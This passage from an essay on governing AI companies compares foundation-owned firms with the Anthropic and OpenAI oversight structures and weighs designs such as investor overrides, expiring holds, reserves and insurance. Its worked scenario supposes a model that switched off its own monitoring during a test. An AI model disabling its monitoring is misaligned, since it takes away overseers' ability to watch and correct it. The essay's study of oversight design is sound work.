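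Anthropic's governance structure may also have helped the company without anyone invoking it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could legally put its principles ahead of a contract. The trust had just gained the right to elect most of the board, so investors would have struggled to install a more accommodating chief executive, though nobody knows whether any wanted to.

Even if Goldblatt is right about February 2026, a company can't rely on its chief executive's conviction alone, because chief executives leave or change their minds. They can also be as stubborn about releasing a model as about withholding one. When Amodei leaves, Anthropic's board will choose his successor, and the trust will have elected most of that board.

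## What do companies controlled by foundations show?

People with no personal claim on a company's profits chose its directors long before AI companies existed. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in Denmark in 1876, and it still controls Carlsberg. Foundations or similar bodies also control the drug company Novo Nordisk and the German engineering company Bosch. Many of these companies have done well, which is decent evidence that a business can last without profit-seeking owners in charge, but they provide much less evidence on whether it can last when its overseers turn down profit.

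### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a self-governing body that has no owners and controls a trading company. Typically an entrepreneur donates shares to it and can never take them back, as Thomsen explains in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018). The foundation's board votes the shares, collects the dividends and follows a charter whose usual goals are to preserve the company and support causes such as research. In most foundations, board members choose their successors.

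Denmark has a regulator for these foundations. It can demand information, and foundations need its approval to change their charters or make any extraordinary business decision that might endanger their purpose. It can also replace a foundation's board, though it rarely does. It can't intervene in ordinary business decisions.

Thomsen (2026) estimates very roughly that there are 2,500 industrial foundations worldwide in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, a Danish overview of the research. Germany has more of them than Denmark, but they matter more to Denmark's economy than to any other, and their companies make up over half of the Danish stock market's value. High taxes on private wealth are probably part of the reason, because founders once had to choose between giving to a foundation and paying the state. The United States discouraged this form of ownership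 in 1969 by heavily taxing private foundations that, together with people connected to them, hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

### Companies with and without outside investors

Some of these companies have outside shareholders and some have none.

| Company | Who controls it | Who is entitled to the profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation with 77% of the votes | The foundation and outside investors |
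| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | The trust, which supports a school, and outside investors |
| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | Mainly a charitable foundation, which holds about 94% of the equity and has no control |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust with all the votes | A nonprofit, which holds all the non-voting shares |

Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, has the same kind of trust as Anthropic, but its trustees have a much easier job. If they give up profit for the environment, the lost money would have gone to a nonprofit that shares their aims, and no investor can threaten to withhold funding. An AI company couldn't copy this arrangement without finding another way to pay for its computers, so Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Hershey are more useful comparisons.

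### Survival, profit and debt

Economic theory gives reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Nobody on the foundation's board gets richer if the company does well, and no bidder can take over a badly run company without the foundation's consent.

The most detailed study of how long foundation-owned companies last is *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018). It compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies had an estimated 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, against 10% for the others. They also borrowed less, with shareholders' money financing 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% for the others.

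Foundation boards weren't especially lenient with managers either. Managers left foundation-owned companies less often overall, but a loss increased departures more than it did at other companies, particularly family firms. Foundations may have found it easier to replace a failing manager than families did to replace a relative.

The broadest evidence on profitability is international. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) covers 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020 and compares the 97 owned by foundations with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies earned 12.1% a year on their assets, before interest, tax and depreciation, while the others earned 10%. Investors also valued the foundation-owned companies more highly, at 1.63 times their assets, compared with 1.32 for the others.

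Lenders also seem to favor companies controlled by foundations. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) describes a study of 411 listed companies between 2003 and 2021. According to Thomsen's overview, the study found that the foundation-controlled companies had better credit ratings and borrowed at lower interest rates, with less collateral and fewer conditions.

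Other results are less favorable. In Thomsen's 2018 review, large Danish foundation-owned companies were more profitable than other large companies from 2000 to 2012, but small ones were less profitable than their peers. In one matched comparison in Germany, foundation-owned companies had a significantly lower return on shareholders' money. In another German study, share prices rose when foundations sold shares but didn't fall significantly when they bought them.

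Slow growth is the most consistent weakness. Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year over the same period, against 6.7% for others. Over twelve years, that compounds to about 76% instead of 118%. Foundations are reluctant to issue shares that would dilute their control or to borrow heavily for acquisitions.

### Could selection explain the results?

Selection could explain much of the advantage, since few founders would set up a foundation to preserve a failing business. Cautious founders may also be more likely both to avoid debt and to choose a foundation, in which case their caution, rather than the foundation, would explain the low debt.

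The survival figures are also skewed in favor of foundation-owned companies, because a founder often creates the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, and companies that fail before then are counted as ordinary failures. Thomsen and colleagues point this out and also compare only the companies that lasted 30 years. Of these, 70% of the foundation-owned ones reached year 60, compared with 20% of the others. This comparison is fairer, but the foundation-owned companies were also much larger, with an average of 817 employees compared with 38. Foundation-owned companies also survived longer than large companies and family firms did. But once the researchers allowed for size and profits, foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or merge in a given year.

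Schröder and Thomsen argue that selection is unlikely to explain their profitability results. The foundations in their sample had held their shares for 44 years on average, and no founder can predict profits that far ahead. They also found stronger results for older foundations. But a company that did badly for decades would probably have closed or been sold before it could enter the sample, which weakens their argument. Companies owned by older foundations have also had more time to drop out.

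The best test is to follow companies that switch. Kuhn and Thomsen did this in a 2015 study, described in the 2018 review, and found no significant change in performance compared with similar companies that didn't switch. Few companies switch, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But the result fits the view that foundation-controlled companies do well mainly because good companies are more likely to choose foundation control. Thomsen now writes that this selection "probably" plays a role.

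Industrial foundations also paid for much of this research. In *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added a missing acknowledgment that nine foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project behind the survival study. Several also supported the international study. Independent replications would be valuable, although the funding doesn't make the results wrong and the researchers report plenty of unwelcome ones.

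The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that overseers without a profit motive will usually ruin a company, but not to show that they improve one.

### The Hershey Trust's abandoned sale

In July 2002 the trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust announced plans to sell the trust's controlling stake in Hershey, the chocolate company. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares, and the trustees wanted to spread the risk. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news.

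Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, sued to stop the sale, saying it would harm the local community. He argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, which presents his conduct as outrageous. He won a preliminary injunction, and in September the trustees gave up the sale and the share price dropped to $65.

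Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimate in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. They used an event study, which separates a share's reaction to news from the movement of the wider market. The trust itself, and so the needy children it exists to help, lost about $850 million of that sum, according to Harvard Law School's *When Sweet Charity Became Bittersweet*.

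These figures measure what a buyer's premium would have been worth to shareholders. They exclude the jobs the town might have lost in a sale, which were the attorney general's stated concern. The shares ended slightly above their starting price, so investors mostly lost a gain they had held for a few weeks.

The trustees and the outside investors were on the same side in this dispute, and a public official overruled both. That is a warning for OpenAI, where two attorneys general are the main enforcers of the nonprofit's promises. An elected official can stop overseers from neglecting the public, but may put the next election's voters ahead of everyone else. To protect local jobs or investment, the official might oppose delaying an AI company's release if the delay would mostly benefit people elsewhere.

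### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, appointed a new chief executive in August 2025 to revive the drug's sales. Its board then proposed adding some new skills to the board while keeping continuity, but the foundation that controls the company wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to a company statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

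On October 21 the company called a special shareholders' meeting. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors stepped down on November 14 and that shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and already chaired the foundation. The foundation held 77% of the votes, so it was certain to win. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reported that Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, abstained and that the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against.

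This is a clear example of a nonprofit overseer using its full power without a staff revolt. The foundation had a majority of the votes, a list of candidates and a chair who knew the business, all of which would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. Even so, 24 days passed between the announcement and the vote. In the imagined dispute at Anthropic, the trustees had three weeks to stop a release and would first have had to look for candidates.

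The intervention also made the foundation and the company less separate. Sørensen told investors that the foundation did not want to be this closely involved in the long term, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma’s Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*, and said he would stay for two to three years. Until he leaves, he is both the company's chair and the person who should judge its chair for the foundation. OpenAI has the same arrangement, with Bret Taylor chairing both of its boards.

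But the foundation acted because the business was struggling. Any large shareholder might have done the same, so the episode is no evidence that the foundation would block a profitable drug it thought was harmful.

### Do these foundations ever have to refuse profit?

Fried and Reiter think the success of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors. The Hershey trustees have a duty to keep the school funded, and they would breach it by choosing directors who put other aims first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first objective is to give its companies a stable basis, which it can meet just by keeping control. Its other objectives, funding research and good causes, depend on dividends. According to Devex's *How Novo Nordisk’s profits are reshaping global health funding*, the foundation's annual grants rose from almost 3.9 billion Danish kroner in 2018 to nearly 10.1 billion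 in 2024 as the company's drugs succeeded.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions can require the companies to give up profit. *Is It Really About Purpose?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) treats Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg as "income-generating" businesses, which nonprofits control for the money. It warns against assuming that every nonprofit owner has a social mission for its company.

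Hwang and Lund (2025) are more hopeful, arguing in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a shared purpose helps explain why nonprofit businesses thrive without shareholder control. Some evidence suggests that these companies treat outsiders better. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs during the financial crisis, though the result was statistically weak. Their earlier work found that such companies had higher environmental and social ratings. Keeping staff through a recession is a real sacrifice, but a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a company's best product.

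Fried and Reiter's distinction is persuasive, and it limits what the survival figures can show. Danish foundations usually have instructions to preserve their companies, so the companies' survival is unsurprising. The companies also protect themselves with low debt and slow growth, which suits a mature brewer. Thomsen considers limited access to new equity the model's main weakness. An AI company that grew as slowly as these companies would be much safer financially, but it would soon fall far behind the frontier.

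### When the overseer owns shares

OpenAI's foundation has features of both types. Like the overseers at Ben & Jerry's, it has a mission that may cost money, but it also owns a little over a fifth of the business, and that stake pays for its grants. If the company failed, the foundation would lose most of its wealth, so it has a strong reason to avoid overreach. It also has a reason to prefer profit. Fried and Reiter note that its directors decide which causes receive the money, so they would have less influence if OpenAI were less profitable.

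The size of this effect depends on how highly the directors value their own grants. In the earlier worked example, overseers gave each dollar that a hold cost the company a weight of *k*. For a foundation that cares only about doing good, the weight would be:

*k* = *s* × *g*

Here *s* is the foundation's share of the company, and *g* is the good it thinks a dollar of grants does, compared with preventing a dollar of harm. With a 22% stake and the same invented firm, where each month's delay costs $0.8 billion and the first month prevents $4 billion of harm, the results are:

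| Overseer | Weight *k* | Length of hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns no shares and ignores the company's losses | 0 | Until the cash runs out |
| Thinks a dollar of grants does $1 of good | 0.22 | 5 months |
| Thinks a dollar of grants does $5 of good | 1.1 | 3 months |
| Thinks a dollar of grants does $10 of good | 2.2 | 2 months |

A modest stake can therefore make a single-minded overseer more sensible, because it gives them a reason to end a hold once further checks achieve little. But overseers who believe that their grants save many lives may release a model sooner than people who gave the company's losses full weight. They could do so in good conscience and without seeking personal gain, so a ban on personal shareholdings wouldn't prevent it.

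OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety questions, which should rule out this reasoning because the foundation is a stockholder. Directors might still argue that the grants serve the mission of making AI benefit humanity. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2026) argues that the law should make nonprofits more independent of outside investors in cases like OpenAI's. That would help against pressure from SoftBank or Microsoft, but not against the foundation's own interest in the share price.

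The foundation could reduce that interest by selling much of its stake and putting the money into other investments, as the Hershey trustees tried to do. In principle, it could still keep control, because a single Class N share is enough to give it a majority of the votes in elections for directors, according to Fried and Reiter. It would then lose much less money from a release hold, but also much less from the company's collapse.

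## Which rules protect the company's survival without giving investors control?

Overseers who own shares have a reason to keep the company alive, but they also have a reason to approve profitable releases. A company can instead have overseers who own no shares and write rules that limit their power when money runs short. Most of these rules give a decision to someone else, such as shareholders, an accountant, an insurer or a judge. Any of them could misuse that power, and some would face the same commercial pressure that the oversight body exists to resist.

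### An override that needs a very large majority

An investor override protects the company from overseers who won't listen to anyone. If an override needs a fraction *T* of all the votes, holders of more than 1 − *T* of the votes can block it by withholding their support.

| Share of all votes needed | Share that can block it | Support needed among those who vote, at 80% turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
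| Two-thirds | More than 33.3% | 83.3% |
| 75% | More than 25% | 93.75% |
| 85% | More than 15% | It can't pass |
| 90% | More than 10% | It can't pass |

Small shareholders in listed companies often don't vote. If removing the overseers requires the votes of 85% of all shares and turnout is 80%, the overseers stay in place even if every vote cast is for removal.

A large investor could abuse an override by threatening to gather the votes whenever a hold became expensive. Fried and Reiter worry little about this because they expect investors to use the override mainly against unreasonable overseers and not when humanity is really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. But shareholders would have to tell the two situations apart, and most of them can't interpret a disputed test result. Overseers may also give in before anyone calls a vote, and Fried and Reiter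 accept that an override makes overseers more likely to do too little.

A blocking group can also abuse its power. A cloud supplier with 16% of the votes could by itself block an override that requires 85%, and might expect a larger contract in return for protecting the overseers.

Anthropic adopted an override of this kind in 2023. Morley and colleagues explain that the threshold for using it was to rise over time, partly because commitment would matter more as the technology grew more powerful. OpenAI's investors have a much weaker power. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the foundation can remove a third of the business's directors in any 12-month period. Only the foundation can appoint replacements, so investors could disrupt the board but not take it over.

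Microsoft could once have blocked even a removal by itself. Its 27% stake in OpenAI at the 2025 conversion was about 36% of the shares outside the foundation, if all of those shares count. If it bought none of the new shares in March 2026, its portion fell to about 30%, slightly less than it would need to block one alone.

### A narrow remit

An oversight body with a narrow remit can veto a release but can't set budgets, prices or salaries. While a release is on hold, managers can still borrow money, cut costs or sell shares, so the people who know the finances remain responsible for keeping the company in business.

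Overseers and managers can both abuse the boundary between safety and business decisions. Overseers can call almost anything a safety matter, even a contract for computing power, because computing power affects how quickly the company can build dangerous models. Managers can make a veto very expensive by promising a new model to a big customer before the tests finish.

OpenAI's safety committee has authority only over certain subjects. It can block any of the business's "actions relating to safety and security" (quoted in Fried and Reiter), but "relating to" could cover a great deal. The Ben & Jerry's directors also had limited authority, yet they and Unilever fought for years over whether it covered sales in Israel.

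A company can also list the decisions that need investors' consent and leave the rest to the overseers. Before Anthropic went public, its charter allowed some board decisions to require approval from either 61% of the directors or one particular director, presumably the one elected by certain preferred shareholders. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of a seven-member board, so they couldn't make those decisions alone. The list was in a private agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it covered only financial decisions or other major ones too.

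Weiss suggests writing safety vetoes into a contract with shareholders who care about the mission. A veto over a few named decisions would leave the rest of the company's control structure unchanged. However, directors' legal duties might sometimes require them to break the contract and pay damages, if that would be better for the company. Weiss thinks profit-minded shareholders would rarely win a lawsuit over this.

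Vetoes may also be less durable than board seats. Van den Hoek thought the Ben & Jerry's directors' control over their own seats was fairly effective, but found that general veto rights gave a social mission little practical protection. If that is right, narrowing a remit to protect the company can take away much of the overseers' power.

### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed American companies. The committee would call for regular safety audits, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and set up a system for holding managers to that framework.

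Fan and Nguyen don't propose giving their committee a veto over releases, so it would be very unlikely to bankrupt a company, but a board controlled by investors could also ignore its advice and release the model. The committee would be useful mainly for getting information to directors who can act on it. An audit committee handles whistleblowers' complaints about accounting, and a safety committee with the same power over complaints about testing could learn about problems that managers had left out of their reports.

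The committee would need experts who don't depend on the industry. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could list willing candidates on its website. This would help startups find people quickly, but the association represents the investors whose influence the committee should limit, so someone else should probably keep the list.

Supporters of the rule acknowledge that it would cost startups money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies the expense. A rule for all AI startups would also reduce the risk that careful companies lose business to careless ones. But a state's corporate law covers only companies incorporated there, and founders can incorporate in another state.

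Weiss, by contrast, sees no basis for making special safety structures a public policy standard. Weiss thinks outside overseers are more likely to help if the company doesn't depend heavily on its investors, the overseers are exceptionally competent, or the technology is mature. The proposed committee would probably put off fewer investors than a powerful outside body, because shareholders would keep their ordinary control.

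### Holds that expire

A company could make every release hold expire after, say, 60 days unless the overseers renew it with written reasons. This might have helped the invented company whose trustees ordered a hold without setting a condition for lifting it. Lenders would have known when the trustees next had to decide, and the trustees couldn't have kept the model back by doing nothing.

Managers could abuse the deadline by sending test results late, so the rule should stop the clock until the results arrive. Overseers could renew a hold by repeating their old reasons. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would make that harder. For example, a five-member body might need three votes for the first 60 days, four for the next 60 and all five after that. But then one member friendly to management could end any hold after 120 days.

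### Thresholds fixed in advance

A company can also decide which test results will stop a release before anyone knows what a delay would cost. For example, it might promise not to release a model that breaks into at least three of ten realistic test networks without help until new safeguards reduce that number to zero. If the overseers can't block a model that stays below the threshold, investors can estimate how often releases will be delayed.

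Whoever designs the tests can abuse this arrangement. Managers could choose easy tests or raise the threshold the week before a launch. A six-month delay before any loosening takes effect would prevent the last-minute change. Overseers could set the threshold so low that every model crosses it.

Anthropic's former commitment to pause shows how a threshold can be written to protect the business. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report that the company used to pause work on a model it classed as dangerous, but said it would stop doing so if a competitor released one as good or better. That exception would have kept Anthropic from falling behind, but it also let the least careful competitor end the pause.

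Thresholds also don't cover dangers that nobody listed. In an abstract on LexBlog, Goldblatt warns of commercial pressure that "never triggers a formal checkpoint". Managers could shorten each of a dozen tests by a day without any model crossing a threshold. OpenAI's committee can halt a model that meets all of the company's thresholds, which closes this gap but makes halts harder for investors to predict.

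### Reserves and insurance

The company could set aside a cash reserve, preferably with an outside trustee, that it could spend only on losses caused by a hold. In the earlier example, each month of delay cost $0.8 billion, so a $4.8 billion reserve would cover six months.

Managers might try to charge unrelated losses to the reserve, or treat an empty reserve as proof that the model is safe enough. Overseers might spend the money too freely because the company can't use it for anything else. The reserve is also expensive to keep, since a fast-growing company could have spent the money on computers.

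Anthropic could afford such a reserve. If a six-month hold cost it a tenth of its revenue, it would lose about $3.4 billion in sales at the third-quarter rate, less than 3% of the cash Mowshowitz counted before the listing. The company also has to pay for its computing contracts out of that cash, but a reserve only has to cover the extra cost of waiting, not every bill due in later years.

Insurance would let a poorer company share the cost. Suppose an insurer expected a one-in-ten chance each year of a four-month hold, at the same $0.8 billion a month. Its expected payout would be:

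0.1 × 4 × $0.8 billion = $0.32 billion a year

The premium would be higher, to cover the insurer's costs and profit. It could be much higher, because there have been too few holds to estimate the odds well.

Managers with a disappointing model might welcome an insured hold, because the insurer would pay for sales that were never going to happen. The insurer would therefore want to inspect the tests and challenge the overseers' reasons, which could be useful because insurers have a financial interest in spotting weak arguments. But an insurer that could cancel the policy after one expensive hold would have the same kind of power as an investor deciding whether to fund the next round.

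### An accountant's certificate

Another possible design would apply when managers say that a hold threatens the company's survival. An independent accountant would have to certify whether the hold would push the company's cash below an agreed minimum, and when. The overseers could ignore claims about solvency until the accountant had certified them. Auditors already make a related judgment when they consider whether a company can stay in business for another year.

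The accountant would still depend on management's forecasts, and managers could bring the crisis forward by signing a large contract just after the hold begins. The certificate should therefore exclude new commitments and any spending the company could postpone.

The choice of accountant is another weak point. A firm that earns large fees from the company may be reluctant to contradict the chief executive, and the overseers could pick a firm known for rejecting every warning. The two sides could agree on a short list before any dispute, and the overseers could choose from it.

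### Courts and attorneys general

An outside arbiter with no stake in the company can settle a dispute. Judges are good at deciding what a document means and whether people followed it, but much less suited to deciding whether a model is dangerous. The rules should therefore give them a question they can answer, such as whether the overseers had the votes to renew a hold.

Either side can take advantage of the time a court case takes. If the hold stays in force during the case, the overseers can win by stalling. If the court lifts it, the managers can release the model before the judge decides.

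OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are the main real-world example in AI. Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials will have the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the agreements well. OpenAI can also ask the officials to loosen the terms. One of the paper's authors told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if it did so, if its structure made it hard to go public "at a reasonable valuation". OpenAI would then be arguing for commercial viability to a public official instead of to its overseers.

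### Telling investors before they buy

Disclosure means telling investors that overseers may sacrifice profit. Those who object can invest elsewhere, and the share price can reflect the risk, but nobody gains new power over the hold.

A company could abuse this by issuing warnings that cover everything but are too long and general to inform anyone. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus is more specific, describing the governance structure as "novel" and setting out the powers of the trust and the founders. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the prospectus's risk section had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

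Despite the prospectus's warnings, the shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors may have accepted the risk that overseers would cost them money, or thought it too small to matter, but the price doesn't show which. A more useful prospectus would state the longest hold the overseers could order and estimate its cost.

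Disclosure to investors does little for anyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus on the risks to the public. Lawfare has argued that disclosure, statements of purpose and fiduciary duties do little to stop a benefit corporation from using the public interest as a pretext. That is a fair objection to relying on disclosure to keep a company honest, but it matters less when disclosure is meant to stop investors from claiming that a hold took them by surprise.

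### Is a mixed structure the problem?

All of these devices assume that a profit-seeking company can have a mission-minded overseer. *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (Levine-Schnur and Ofir, 2025) argues that this combination is structurally flawed. According to the paper, for-profit companies can grow but may damage the quality of the knowledge their models produce, while nonprofits protect their mission but struggle to raise money. In its view, a hybrid like OpenAI has the weaknesses of both forms without their strengths, a problem it calls "dual incoherence".

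*Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) presents lawmakers with two options. One is to make nonprofit control binding, with a mission that outsiders can enforce, independent governance and a regulator. The other is to accept that for-profit companies will dominate and to regulate them through competition law, transparency requirements and safety rules. The article praises Apertus, an open-source language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center built as public infrastructure.

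Industry-wide safety rules would solve part of the viability problem, because a company's rivals would have to follow them too. Apertus is less helpful as an example for OpenAI or Anthropic, because it doesn't show how a nonprofit could pay for computing on their scale.

Levine-Schnur and Ofir claim that nonprofit control in these hybrids is only symbolic. They rely heavily on Altman's return in 2023, and Kolter's later testimony about delayed releases is evidence against their claim.

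### One dispute under three sets of rules

Suppose a company has $9 billion in cash. Its new model switched off its own monitoring during a test, and outside experts need six months to find out why. Management says a six-month hold would cost $1.5 billion a month and use up all the company's cash. Releasing the model would cut the loss to $0.5 billion a month.

| Time | Override and disclosure | Expiring hold and accountant | Threshold, reserve, insurance and court |
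| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | The overseers order six months | The overseers order two months | The test result triggers a hold |
| Two months | Shareholders vote on an override | The overseers renew for two months | The reserve is paying |
| Four months | The overseers can still lift the hold | The overseers renew for one month, the most the accountant allows | A judge has ruled on whether the insurer must pay |
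| End of the hold | After two months or six | After five months | After four months or six |
| Cash left at the end | $6 billion or nothing | $3 billion | $3 billion or $2 billion |

Under the override, shareholders can end the hold with 75% of all votes. Founders with 18% support the overseers, holders of 73% want the model released, and a pension fund has the remaining 9%. If the fund joins the majority, the override passes with 82%. If it abstains, the override fails, and the hold lasts until the experts finish or the overseers give in. The prospectus warned investors about such holds, so they have little basis to sue. But the company will soon need new money, and the investors who lost the vote can make lifting the hold a condition of providing it.

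With the accountant, the rules end a hold when cash reaches a $3 billion floor. On management's figures that would happen after four months. The accountant finds that $0.3 billion of the monthly loss is for expansion that the company could postpone, which leaves $1.2 billion:

($9 billion − $3 billion) ÷ $1.2 billion = 5 months

The overseers get one month more than management wanted, but the experts still don't finish. Investors have no vote at any stage. The company then has $3 billion, which gives it six months at the lower rate of loss to find more money.

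In the last version, the company had promised in advance to hold any model that switched off its monitoring. It had also put $4 billion of its $9 billion in a reserve and bought insurance for two more months. The reserve covers the extra $1 billion a month for four months, and ordinary cash covers the rest. The hold lasts only while the reserve or the insurance is paying.

The insurer then refuses to pay, claiming that the company started the tests late. A judge can settle that from emails and invoices without deciding whether the model is safe. If the insurer loses, the experts get their full six months. If it wins, the hold ends after four months, so managers who want an early release have a reason to start the tests late and argue the company's case badly. The overseers would therefore need the right to argue the case themselves.

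## Where should the line between independence and viability lie?

People who disagree about the figures in those rules, such as the $3 billion floor or the 75% vote, often disagree about why a careful AI company should stay in business at all. Some think only the mission matters. Anthropic argues that a careful company does more good by surviving, and perhaps by leading. Others would let investors or governments decide when safety has become too expensive.

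### The mission comes before the company

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. On this view, the company's survival has no value apart from the good it does. A company can sometimes do more for its mission by stopping than by carrying on, and in that case overseers whose duty is to the mission should let it stop.

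The Charter applies this reasoning to one situation, in which a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

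According to press accounts, OpenAI director Helen Toner went further during the crisis of November 2023, telling executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Under the Charter, OpenAI would step aside for a project it trusted, but no such project was ready to take over in 2023. A company's models and staff can outlast it, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to join Microsoft. Destroying OpenAI would probably have moved the same work to a company with no nonprofit board above it.

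People who put the mission first can accept all of that. They would count the consequences of a company's collapse as part of the mission, and those consequences may have been a good reason to preserve OpenAI in 2023. They object only to treating a company's survival as valuable in itself.

OpenAI seems less attached to this position than it was. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the Charter's promise and the cap on investors' returns as two ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles without repeating the promise, and Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

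That reading may go too far. Altman didn't write that his principles replace the Charter, which the business still has to follow. He also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But this commitment is much looser than the Charter's, with no trigger and no promise to stop competing.

The Charter also leaves the decision to the company that would lose from it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning the AI race. If OpenAI's directors agreed, and also thought Anthropic trustworthy and likely to build AGI within two years, the Charter would require them to start helping Anthropic. There is no public sign that they have considered whether this applies. They could easily avoid the obligation by deciding that Anthropic isn't "value-aligned", a term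 the Charter doesn't define.

### A careful company has to survive, and perhaps lead

Anthropic's case for staying in the race has four steps:

1. Other developers, including some in authoritarian countries, will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The danger depends heavily on how they build it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can change how others build it.
4. It can stay at the frontier only by succeeding commercially.

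If all four are true, a hold that causes the company to lose its position could make AI more dangerous overall, even if it makes the company's own models safer.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the influence in the third step a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is only his impression as a chief executive. GovAI, a policy research group, provides better evidence in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which notes that companies' safety frameworks have been a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

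Anthropic was a far smaller company when it published its first framework in September 2023, so it didn't need to dominate the market to have that influence. Amodei grants that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If second or third place is enough, overseers can impose much longer holds than if the company has to be first.

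Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to lead, Anthropic pushes others to race too. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he believes Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

### What replaced the promise to pause

According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to being tied "to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to be tempted, and a company that expects commercial pressure has the same reason to commit itself in advance.

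The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 gives the reasoning. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet, so it gave up the promise before keeping it had caused the company to lose its position.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

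| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| No rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Rivals have one or soon will, and all can make a strong case that theirs is safe | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Rivals have one or soon will, and at least one can't make that case | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" |

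Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest in the last situation, because a careless rival can release its model at any time. Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve the company's regular risk reports. But if a report justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

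This is the closest the trustees come to a veto of their own. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval of the reviewers. But managers write the report, so they can influence how much the comparison with rivals appears to matter. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trustees, even without their consent.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and now expected it to take no safety measures that would much interfere with its business plans. Two months later, Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos, which is some evidence against that prediction, although the decision did not visibly hurt the business.

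### If survival means keeping up

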